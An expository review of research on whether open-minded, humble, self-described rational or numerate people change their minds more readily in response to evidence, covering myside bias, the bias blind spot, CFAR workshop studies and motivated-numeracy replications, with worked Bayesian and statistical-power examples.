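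Scores on scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predict how well people reason on many tasks. In one, people read about Linda, a woman who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak's 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, which covers problems like this as well as probability and overconfidence. For 17 of the 20, the scale improved predictions beyond cognitive ability alone.

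The exception is myside bias, the bias that open-mindedness should reduce most. When participants in one study wrote arguments about several issues, those who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) favoured their own side as much as anyone else. Another study by the same group measured the bias in both the arguments people produced and their ratings of evidence, and neither measure correlated significantly with AOT or need for cognition. A separate laboratory likewise found that AOT scores were unrelated to the bias in people's ratings of arguments. Baron had defined AOT partly as the avoidance of myside bias, and Stanovich and Toplak call the findings an embarrassment to that view.

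Their explanation is that people hold some beliefs much more tightly than others. If you landed on a planet exactly like Earth and learned that the roses there are always brown, you would accept it without a struggle. If you learned that its inhabitants considered left-handed people morally inferior, you would argue with them. Your view of left-handers is a conviction, a belief backed by emotion and self-image that often comes from a wider outlook on the world. No observation could refute it as directly as looking at a garden could refute a claim about roses.

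According to Stanovich and Toplak, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scales measure a tendency to step back from a tempting first response and consider an alternative. That tendency is enough to solve the Linda problem, where people usually sense a conflict between two answers. When a conviction is at stake, they may not notice any conflict, or may notice it but find the conviction too strong to set aside. Baron similarly suggests that people can sincerely endorse open-minded standards and follow them on most subjects, but fail to apply them on some subjects where they are strongly committed.

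One objection is that the studies may have missed a real link because myside bias is hard to measure. Researchers often score it as a difference, such as a person's average rating of arguments for their own side minus their average rating of arguments for the other. Each average contains some random error, and subtracting one from the other keeps the error from both but removes much of what they have in common. Suppose each average has a reliability of 0.8 (where 1 would mean no random error) and the two have a correlation of 0.6. The reliability of the difference is then

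(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

If open-mindedness really correlated at −0.30 with myside bias, a researcher using this measure and a good AOT scale would expect to see a correlation of only about −0.19, because of measurement noise. A study of 100 people would have roughly an even chance of detecting it. The same noise would make a person's bias on one topic look unrelated to their bias on another, a pattern Stanovich and Toplak cite in support of their explanation. But noise should not consistently reverse a relationship, and some studies have found that higher scorers are more biased.

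*Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) reports three studies in which people high in actively open-minded thinking (AOT), intellectual humility and need for cognition favoured their own side more, but also judged the arguments for it more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that these people's bias may reflect careful thought they had already given to the issue. This is possible, and it resembles the Bayesian defence of referees who mark down studies that contradict a well-founded theory. However, judging the arguments for one's own side accurately doesn't show that one treats the other side fairly.

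A thesis from the same university, *Exploring the Positive Engagement of Opposing Ideas Through Intellectual Dispositions*, found that people with higher AOT scores generally sought out opposing views less and rated them lower, though they put more effort into understanding them. Perhaps people who think they have weighed both sides feel they have done enough.

Stanovich and Toplak also doubt that myside bias is always a mistake. If they are right, it is less surprising that open-minded people show it, but myside bias is also a less useful measure of who responds best to evidence. They conclude that to learn how someone treats evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to present evidence against a specific belief and see how the person responds.

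### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility overlaps with actively open-minded thinking (AOT) but focuses more on the self. Some humility questionnaires ask only whether people question their opinions and are open to revising them. Broader ones also ask whether they respect people who disagree, or feel threatened when someone challenges them.

*Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined 27 papers with 33,814 participants. Intellectually humbler people were less likely to believe misinformation, but the average correlation was small (−0.15). If people were split in half by humility, about 45% of the humbler half would believe more misinformation than the typical person, compared with 55% of the other half. The link was a little stronger for pseudoscience (−0.20) than for fake news (−0.12) or conspiracy theories (−0.11), and broader humility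 questionnaires found stronger links.

Results also varied widely between studies. Bowes and Fazio estimate that the true correlation would fall between −0.41 and +0.11 in 90% of new studies of the same kind, so in some settings humility would make no difference or go with slightly more false belief. The correlation with behaviour was larger, at 0.30, but 47 of the 60 results behind it concerned precautions against COVID-19, such as social distancing. The correlation with looking up information that contradicts one's own view was about 0.14 and not statistically significant.

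Like the AOT surveys, nearly all of this research records what people believe, not whether they change their minds. Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, measured change directly. In their first study, they asked 2,361 Americans whether childhood vaccines can be unsafe for healthy children and kept those who did not disagree, which left 495 after exclusions for inattention. Participants filled in three humility questionnaires and answered ten questions about the dangers of vaccines on scales from 0 to 100. They could then open up to five links, each with a short piece of information on the benefits of vaccines, before answering the ten questions again. A second study did much the same with people who believed that the 2020 presidential election had been rigged, and questioned them again two months later.

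Humbler people opened more of the opposing information, and people who opened more of it moved further from the false belief. But humility did not directly predict how far people moved. Gollwitzer and colleagues see this as moderate support for the idea that humility helps people revise beliefs, and suggest that other ways of fighting misinformation may work better.

The result is uncertain because participants chose whether to open the links. Those who did may already have been wavering, and the reading itself may have changed little. Gollwitzer and colleagues also added 316 people to the vaccine study after the first 179 showed no significant link from humility through reading to belief change. This makes false positives more likely, though they disclosed it and adjusted their statistics.

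The vaccine study found no direct link with humility, though it was calculated to have about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as 1.7 points on the belief scale for each point of humility on a seven-point scale. That calculation assumed that humility scores had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, close to the maximum of 2.8 that would occur only if everyone scored either 1 or 7. If the real standard deviation was closer to 1, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, and it could have missed a modest benefit of humility. The slight link between humility and updating among McDiarmid's psychologists would fit with a small effect of that kind.

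Researchers disagree about whether humility does better than AOT at reducing bias. *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) describes research led by Shauna Bowes that found humbler people were less biased towards their own political side. The thesis on opposing ideas also found that humbler people were more likely to seek out and appreciate opposing views, especially when the questionnaire asked about valuing contrary evidence, not just admitting one's limits. Han and colleagues found the opposite for myside bias. These studies used different tasks and questionnaires, and it is unclear which difference matters.

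### Asking for evidence on one topic and not on another

Baron's explanation implies that the standards people apply depend on the subject. *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (Baron and Streicher, 2021) reports four studies of this, each with 108 to 166 adults from the same panel. Participants read 20 or 32 short examples of someone thinking something through, then said whether the person should look for problems with their favoured option and whether they should consider alternatives.

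People wanted much more scrutiny in some cases than in others. In one study, they thought it most important for a scientist who seems to have found the cause of a disease to look for problems with the idea before publishing, and least important for someone who has found a birthday present the recipient would like. In another study, they wanted the most scrutiny from a scientist unsure whether a new virus is contagious, and the least from a woman who likes peanuts and wonders whether her salad dressing contains any.

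Some of this variation is sensible, because looking for contrary evidence takes time and a mistake about a salad matters little. But the examples do not include religion or politics, where people may think scrutiny is out of place even though a mistake might matter a lot. Pennycook and colleagues cite research by Metz, Weisberg and Weisberg in which some people thought that evidence and scientific consensus should decide what to believe, while others also treated "knowledge of the heart" as central. Someone in the second group who keeps a belief despite the evidence is following their own standard.

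Baron and Streicher also found that people who asked for more scrutiny than average in one example tended to do so in the rest. The general AOT questionnaire predicted these answers less dependably. In the first study it predicted answers to the unimportant examples poorly, and in the second this pattern almost reversed.

People who say beliefs should follow evidence may not apply that standard to all their own beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who show strong myside bias on one issue do not tend to show it on others, and that some beliefs reliably provoke more bias than others, whoever holds them. If so, it may be more useful to ask which beliefs resist evidence than which people do. A physicist could drop a hypothesis about neutrinos but ignore good evidence about school funding, and a single score for open-mindedness would not show the difference.

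### Can people learn it?

If AOT is a set of standards, teachers should be able to teach it, and many courses in critical thinking try to. In 2015 Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from experiments and similar studies of such teaching. On average, the teaching raised scores on standardised tests of critical thinking by 0.30 standard deviations, enough for the average student who received it to do better than about 62% of those who did not. These tests mostly measure how well students analyse arguments, and a higher score does not mean that a student will give up a favourite belief.

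The correlations with humility give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose a course raised humility by 0.30 standard deviations, and that the whole link between humility and misinformation were causal. Belief in misinformation would then fall by

0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 standard deviations

which would be almost impossible to notice.

Teaching people what to do when they judge evidence may reduce bias more than teaching them to value open-mindedness. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the capital punishment experiment, in which each side had favoured the studies that agreed with it. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction corrected the bias more than the first. People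 who want to be objective may not know how, and the question gives them a specific way to check their judgment.

The experimenters prompted participants while they were reading the studies, so the experiment doesn't show that people would keep asking the question unprompted a month later, about a different subject. Stanovich and Toplak put more hope in institutions that enforce such habits. A scientist who fully expects a drug to work still has to test a control group, so she sets aside her beliefs during the trial whether or not she is open-minded.

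## Do people who call themselves rational or objective change their minds more?

Most people believe they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. A scientist, for example, can accept that researchers in general need control groups and still suspect that she could manage without one. If people are usually mistaken about this, we can learn little about how they will treat evidence from whether they call themselves rational or objective. Thinking of themselves that way could even make them harder to persuade.

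### Seeing bias in other people

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) described 14 common biases to participants, avoiding words like "bias" and "error" where they could. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they showed each tendency and how much the average American did. A person's blind spot was the difference between the two ratings, averaged over all 14 biases. The table gives some of the average ratings from their first study, of 172 online workers.

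| Tendency | Average American | Self |
|---|---|---|
| Doing or believing things because many others do | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Strengthening a belief after seeing evidence against it | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Taking credit for success but not blame for failure | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Being harder on evidence that one's own habits are dangerous | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The second row is about belief updating. These people thought that the average American tends to stick to a belief when the evidence goes against it, and that they themselves did this much less.

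In the next study, 85% of 661 people had a clear blind spot and only one showed the reverse pattern, so the headline of Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot* (Rea, 2015), is slightly exaggerated.

Intelligence does not remove the blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to classic reasoning errors, and also tested whether they made those errors. People who scored higher on cognitive ability or actively open-minded thinking (AOT) had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Scopelliti and colleagues found that the size of the blind spot correlated only weakly with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test (0.10 for verbal and −0.13 for maths), though better-educated people had somewhat smaller blind spots.

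If people judged their own biases accurately, those who claimed to be unusually free of an error should make it less often, but West and his colleagues found hardly any connection. This is better evidence of misjudgment than the fact that most people rate themselves less biased than average, because most people can be below average if a few are extremely biased. For example, if nine people have a bias score of 3 and a tenth scores 10, the average is 3.7 and nine out of ten are below it.

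The usual explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. People deciding whether a speaker's good looks influenced them search their memory for signs of it and find none, because biases mostly operate unnoticed. When they judge whether somebody else was influenced, they look at what that person did. The psychologist Emily Pronin, who helped to develop this account, adds in a review that people keep claiming to be objective even after learning how common biases are (Pronin, 2006).

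Joyce Ehrlinger, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross found that people admit to bias more readily in the abstract than in any specific case. They also found that people see their own personal connection to an issue as a source of insight, but see the personal connection of someone who disagrees with them as a source of bias. A researcher can therefore sincerely say that she has biases like everybody else, while denying that any of them affects her opinion of a rival's paper.

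Knowing about biases may not help either. In three large studies, Wang and Jeon (2020, *Bias in bias recognition*) found that the gap between how biased people thought they were and how biased they thought others were was especially large among those who believed strongly that biases exist. The gap faded when participants predicted their own and other people's behaviour at the same time. This remedy seems unreliable, because participants in Scopelliti and colleagues' studies also rated both themselves and others on each bias, and the gap remained large.

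A blind spot can make people update less even if they calculate correctly. Suppose Carla is 80% sure that a drug works, and an equally well-informed colleague concludes that it doesn't. If Carla thinks her colleague gets such questions right 80% of the time, the colleague's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This should lower Carla's odds from 4 to 1 to even odds, or 50%. If she thinks her colleague is biased and right only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and she remains 73% sure. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias.

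### How scientists rate themselves

*Biases in ecological research* surveyed ecologists, who thought the risk of bias was much lower in their own studies than in those of others in their field. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones, and twice as large among men as among women. Senior scientists may have learned to be more careful, but the survey can't show whether their work was less biased.

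Researchers also rate their own conduct highly. In a survey of 11,050 researchers in Sweden, published in 2024 by Amanda Lindkvist, Lina Koppel and Gustav Tinghög, about 44% said they followed good research practice better than colleagues in their field, and about 1% said they followed it less well. Coosje Veldkamp and colleagues reported in 2017 that scientists from more than 60 countries considered scientists more objective, rational and open-minded than other highly educated people. The American public thought so too, but saw a smaller difference.

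Vivalt and Coville gave researchers and online workers the same kind of evidence and found that both groups fell short of the Bayesian benchmark by similar amounts.

### Feeling objective and acting on it

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen argued in 2007 that feeling objective can make people act on their prejudices. Their participants assessed a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job. Some first answered a short questionnaire about how rational and objective they were. Most people say they are both, so the questionnaire reminded them that they saw themselves as objective. These participants discriminated against women more than the others did, especially if they held stereotyped beliefs. Uhlmann and Cohen suggested that people who feel objective assume a thought must be valid because it is theirs.

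This would matter for belief updating, since someone who trusts whatever comes to mind will see less need to check it against the evidence. But the finding is not secure. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that four students at Hiroshima University repeated the second experiment with male students and found no significant effects. This does not refute the original, since the different country and the small project's limited power could explain the result.

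Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tested the idea on age discrimination. Participants assessed a younger or an older applicant and answered questions that encouraged them to see themselves as either objective or biased. Both sets of questions increased discrimination against the older applicant. If thinking about one's biases has the same effect as thinking about one's objectivity, feeling objective can't be the whole explanation.

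### Asking people to be fair

People who already feel objective may see nothing to correct when asked to be fair. That would explain why, in the capital punishment experiment in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), asking people to imagine the opposite result reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with about 150 participants in total. The second was about judging personality. People who want to know whether someone is an extravert tend to ask questions such as what she would do to liven up a party, which make almost anyone sound like an extravert. Here too, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced this bias more than telling them to be fair. It worked whether the researchers gave an explicit instruction or made the opposite possibility more obvious in the materials.

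Later results are mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the method reduces anchoring in experts, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number one has just heard. When car experts in Germany valued a used car after hearing a suggested price, the suggestion influenced them less if they listed reasons it might be wrong. However, people usually have little emotional stake in the price of a used car.

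A more recent preregistered experiment compared three methods: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and telling them about social norms. Without any of these, people preferred to read articles on their own side and rated them more favourably. Information about norms made people's choice of reading more balanced, but considering the opposite did not clearly do so. None of the methods significantly reduced bias in the ratings, which was the bias that Lord and colleagues had corrected. The value of considering the opposite on contested questions is therefore less certain than the 1984 results alone suggest.

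### Identifying with reason, science or unbelief

Some people think relying on logic and evidence is a moral duty. Tomas Ståhl, Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka called this attitude moralised rationality, and in 2016 they published a questionnaire to measure it, which they tested in eight studies. The attitude differed from thinking it important to be rational oneself. People who scored high were less likely to hold common beliefs that lack scientific support. They were also more willing to punish people who formed beliefs irrationally and to give to a charity that fights irrational beliefs.

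None of this shows that high scorers revise their beliefs more. Treating rationality as a duty could make people more willing to admit mistakes, because clinging to an error would be a moral failing, or less willing, because admitting to a silly belief would mean confessing to a moral failing. Moral feeling can also change what people count as evidence. In one pair of experiments, even people who thought beliefs should rest on empirical evidence treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion.

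Trusting science can lead people to believe falsehoods that look scientific. Thomas O'Brien, Ryan Palmer and Dolores Albarracín (2021) ran four preregistered experiments with 1,991 Americans, who read false stories about a fictional virus created as a weapon or about genetically modified food causing cancer. Some versions of the stories referred to scientists and research, and people who trusted science were more likely to believe and share these versions. Reminding participants of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the false claims, but reminding them of the value of trusting science did not.

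It is hard to call these people irrational, since most claims backed by genuine research are more reliable than those that aren't, and participants had no easy way to check. In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave a high likelihood ratio to what looked like scientific evidence. The habit that leads them to accept good research quickly can also lead them to accept good imitations. A scientist could probably spot a fake in her own specialty, but outside it she would rely on much the same cues as other people.

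Atheists often present their position as the result of following evidence. Filip Uzarevic, Vassilis Saroglou and Magali Clobert (2017) questioned 788 Christians, atheists and agnostics in Britain, France and Spain. The atheists and agnostics described themselves as less dogmatic than the Christians did, but they were less tolerant of statements that contradicted each other and less ready to consider perspectives different from their own.

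The contradiction test is debatable, since rejecting two incompatible statements is often just good logic. The result on perspectives is more informative because it came from a task that measured myside bias, not from people's opinions of themselves. That result may apply mainly to countries like these, where unbelief is common and respectable. An atheist who left a religious community despite personal hardship has changed her mind at least once, and would have little in common with someone who grew up without religion.

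### The rationalist community

The people who most explicitly identify as rational belong to a loose movement that formed around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many also read the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex* and now writes *Astral Codex Ten*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit, grew out of the same community and teaches its methods in workshops.

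Members argue that changing one's mind is a skill people can practise. Yudkowsky titled one series of essays *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. He and others encourage readers to state beliefs as probabilities, make predictions they can check later, and say "oops" when they are wrong. Alexander has graded his own yearly predictions in public and keeps a list of his mistakes. These practices have the advantage of being specific, like asking oneself about the opposite result, and don't depend on a general resolution to be fair.

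Critics doubt that this makes the group unusually objective. The economist Tyler Cowen told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2017 that the rationality community was "just another kind of religion", and objected to the idea that it had a truly objective vantage point. Within the group, Alexander argued in a 2009 essay, *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, that studying rationality beyond the basics had brought its students few visible practical benefits.

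LessWrong has surveyed its readers in most years since 2009, with between 61 and 3,083 responses each time. The 2024 survey had 279 respondents, of whom 92% were male at birth and more than half worked or studied in computing. The surveys often include calibration questions, which test whether people who say they are 70% sure are right about 70% of the time.

In the comments on *2012 survey results* (2012), a reader objected that the survey had used only one calibration question. Suppose respondents are 50% sure of their answers to two questions, and 30% of them are right about one and 70% about the other. They are perfectly calibrated overall, but a survey with only the harder question would make them look badly overconfident. The 2024 survey used several questions, but no comparison group answered them, so nobody could say whether the scores were good. Calibration also differs from belief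 updating, because a person can give sensible probabilities and then fail to revise them when new evidence arrives.

Repeated surveys can also give a false impression that readers have changed their minds. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), Alexander compares what his readers said about Long COVID in 2022, 2024 and 2025, but warns that the samples are small and weak. Comparing opinions this way would have a further problem, because different people answer each year. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 44% of respondents had not taken an earlier one. If 40% of returning readers accepted a claim, as they always had, and 70% of newcomers did, support would rise from 40% to 53% without anyone changing their mind.

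In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015), a CFAR researcher, surveyed people about a week before they attended a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 took the second. Their average age was 27. Keys reports improvements in happiness, satisfaction with work and several other areas, but the measures closest to changing one's mind barely moved.

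| Measure | Change after a year (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and completing projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| Discussing one's own biases with someone | +0.17 | No |
| Openness to ideas | +0.06 | No |

In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though many people say there is no way to tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. So that no one could answer from memory, CFAR gave the puzzle to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. Before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, and afterwards 43% did. Reliably detecting a difference that small would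 take about 450 people in each half, and CFAR had about 60. In an earlier study by Toplak and Stanovich, 14% of participants solved the puzzle, so the people who come to workshops may already reason better than most.

Keys acknowledges that the study's main weakness is its lack of a control group, but defends the results on two grounds. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, much less than the 0.24 he found. For two of the workshops, CFAR followed up with people who had not replied until 88% had answered, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. He is more doubtful about measures where the workshop may have taught people which answer sounds best, such as whether they plan for obstacles. CFAR also hopes to improve how people form beliefs, but the study did not focus on this, so whether the workshops do so remains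 open.

CFAR had come closer to a proper test in 2012, when it randomly admitted 15 applicants to early workshops and used 17 others as a control group. At first it also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned about what to believe. It dropped that measure before collecting any follow-up data because the scores were unreliable and took a lot of work. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. When readers asked why CFAR was not reacting more strongly, staff replied that they had never thought those measures were likely to improve and had run the trial mainly to find hypotheses worth testing.

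That could sound like the excuses Kahneman described after unwelcome results, but the trial was too small to justify a large change of mind. With 32 people, it had a good chance of detecting only effects of about one standard deviation or more. If the workshops had a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a non-significant result would occur about 87% of the time, compared with 95% if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.87/0.95, or about 0.9, so the result should hardly have changed the odds of a modest benefit. The staff were right not to give up on the workshops because of this trial, but it would have been just as wrong to treat it as support.

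*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) is the nearest thing to an experiment on belief change in the community. About 3,600 readers of Alexander's blog each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four of the essays argued that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

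Readers rated their concern about the danger from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.5 points, and the readers of the four essays ended significantly more concerned than the placebo group. No essay clearly raised concern more than the others. When 2,347 people answered again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Alexander asked only half the readers for a rating beforehand, to check whether giving one affected the later rating, and it did not.

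The 38% of these readers who had only a little familiarity with the subject became 0.8 points more concerned, which implies a rise of about 0.3 points among the better-informed majority. If that majority had already taken these arguments into account, they may have moved because they found something new in the essays, or because they were being polite. One commenter suggested politeness, since anyone could guess the purpose of an essay on the dangers of AI, and wondered whether a less popular author would get the same result. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had not guessed, and had asked what their essay had to do with AI.

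Even if every reader answered sincerely, nobody knows how much a perfect Bayesian would have changed their view after reading those essays. The essays argued for a view already common among Alexander's readers, so the experiment didn't test how they respond to unwelcome evidence. It included no one from outside his readership, so it can't show whether his readers were easier or harder to persuade than other people. No controlled comparison of that kind appears to exist for LessWrong readers, *Astral Codex Ten* readers or people who have attended CFAR workshops.

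## Do reasoning skill and political identity decide who follows the evidence?

Scientists and committed rationalists are probably better than most people at handling numbers and solving puzzles like the one about Jack, Anne and George. Researchers have rarely compared how these groups and the public respond to evidence, but they have often tested whether reasoning skill helps ordinary people follow it. Most of this work is about American politics, where Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts as well as values. Surveys on climate change, fracking and several other issues find that skilled reasoners in the two parties disagree more than less skilled ones do, although their ability to understand the evidence might be expected to bring them closer together.

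Dan Kahan explains this by what he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, because a single vote or purchase is too small to matter. But a person whose opinion offends friends or colleagues can lose their trust, or even a job. People therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, and those who reason well are better at finding grounds for it. Kahan considers this rational for each individual, though it can be disastrous for a democracy if everyone does it. He expects it only where a factual belief has become a sign of group loyalty, which is rare. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

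### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this explanation against a simpler one, that people disagree about scientific questions because many can't follow the evidence. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults nine short word problems measuring numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. The average score was 3.7. Each person then read about an imaginary experiment. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes on some patients and left others untreated for two weeks.

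| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without totals or percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

The data suggest that the cream did harm, since about 75% of the patients who used it got better, against 84% of those who did not. These rates are the right comparison because the raw counts make the cream look effective. Among users, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while only 107 non-users got better. But most non-users also recovered, and there were more than twice as many users as non-users.

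Some participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, which made the cream look harmful at first glance but helpful on a proper reading. Others saw the numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that hadn't, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Kahan and colleagues also swapped these headings for half of the participants. The correct answer was therefore sometimes that the ban went with less crime, as liberals tend to expect, and sometimes that it went with more, as conservatives tend to expect.

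Overall, 59% of answers were wrong. On the skin cream table, numeracy helped a great deal and politics made no difference. Three-quarters of people in the top tenth for numeracy got it right, compared with just under 50% of the top half. On the gun ban table, only 57% of the top tenth got it right. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much better someone who solved seven of the nine numeracy problems would do on the gun ban table than someone who solved three.

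| | Data suit the person's politics | Data go against the person's politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points better (±20) | 11 points better (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points better (±16) | 3 points better (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped only people whose politics the data supported. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. This extra bias among highly numerate people is called motivated numeracy.

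Kahan and colleagues think numerate people stopped at their first impression if they liked it, and worked through the numbers if they didn't. Less numerate people often couldn't find the error in a first impression they disliked. If everyone had given their party's answer without looking at the table, less numerate people would have done as well as numerate ones whenever that answer was right, but they did worse.

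### Two reasons for caution

The experiment was not very precise. The 20-point difference (45 versus 25) has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4. Even if it were 20, a second experiment of the same precision would have only about a 69% chance of finding a statistically significant result. If the true difference were 10, the chance would be about 23%.

People may also have had another reason to look harder at unwelcome numbers. Suppose Maria is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime and expects a competent study to show it. She knows from experience that her first impression of a table is right about 80% of the time. If it agrees with her expectation, the chance that she has misread the table is

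(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3%

and if it disagrees, the chance is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

Even if Maria did not care which side was right, she would be sensible to check her work in the second case and save her effort in the first. An accountant who adds up a column again only when the total looks strange does the same thing. This habit leaves errors uncorrected when they fit expectations, as it did in this experiment, but it doesn't require loyalty to a group.

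Consistent with this account, participants of all political views were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that crime rose after a ban. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people on both sides expected the ban not to work.

### Did the finding hold up?

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, count four early attempts to repeat the experiment as successes. Kahan and Peters repeated the original with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka extended it to health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on guns, and Nurse and Grant asked 504 Australians about climate change.

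In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman found that politics affected people's answers but that numeracy did not increase the effect. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, highly numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Numerate people may therefore be biased when they have to interpret data themselves but good at recognising the correct interpretation when they see it. A post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether the study was a convincing replication.

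Connor and colleagues tested the idea outside the United States with 746 people, mostly British. They replaced the gun ban with a stricter immigration policy and asked whether it had made recent immigrants more or less radicalised. Participants' answers depended on whether the data suited their outlook, but highly numerate people were no more polarised than the rest. The researchers still say they reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect", because they use the name for any failure to apply one's skills to unwelcome data. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts the study among those that did not find the effect.

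This study had only a modest chance of detecting a difference between more and less numerate people. Connor and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, and only about half of the 746 participants saw the immigration table. Everyone spent about ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand, which could have changed how they approached the numbers.

The difficulty of the table could matter too, since an easy one leaves little room for skill. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* describes a study in which 1,202 online workers each read six tables on subjects such as guns, welfare and migraine medicine. The researchers made some versions easier by using round numbers and adding totals. Numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, and people were more often right when the answer suited their politics. But by an oversight, comparing the two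 numbers in the top row always gave the right answer, even in the difficult versions. That shortcut always failed in Kahan's table, which is why numerate people had an advantage there. The six-table study is therefore a poor test of whether numerate people use their skill selectively.

Two larger studies provide better tests. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis before collecting data and used a sample large enough to detect the effect reliably, but did not find it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand took account of criticisms of earlier replications and drew a large random sample of Americans instead of relying on volunteers. They also found no link.

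The size of these studies matters because finding no effect is stronger evidence against one if the study would probably have detected it. If the true difference is 20 points, a study with a 69% chance of detecting it finds nothing 31% of the time. If there is no difference, it finds nothing 95% of the time. Finding nothing therefore cuts the odds of a 20-point difference by a factor of about three. If the study had a 95% chance of detecting the difference, finding nothing would cut those odds by a factor of 19.

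Research on COVID-19 adds to the doubts. In *The Role of Motivated Science Reception and Numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel found that people with higher numeracy were *less* biased when interpreting pandemic statistics. An experiment on lockdowns, vaccination and masks with 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans found no politically motivated reasoning at any level of reasoning skill.

These results suggest that people often read political data in a way that suits their side, but that numerate people are probably not much more prone to this than others. The evidence against a 20-point difference is fairly strong. A difference of a few points is harder to rule out, and so is a larger one confined to certain issues, such as guns. The later studies also do not show that numeracy generally protects people from political bias, since most of them found no relationship between the two.

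### Separating party from prior belief

Even a reliable replication would leave open whether party loyalty causes the bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand discuss this problem in *Bayesian or biased?*, using an earlier experiment by Kahan as an example. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short trick problems, and then judged whether it was a valid test of open-mindedness. Kahan told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. Left-leaning participants thought the test more valid when told the first, and right-leaning participants when told the second. The gap was widest among those who scored highest on the test.

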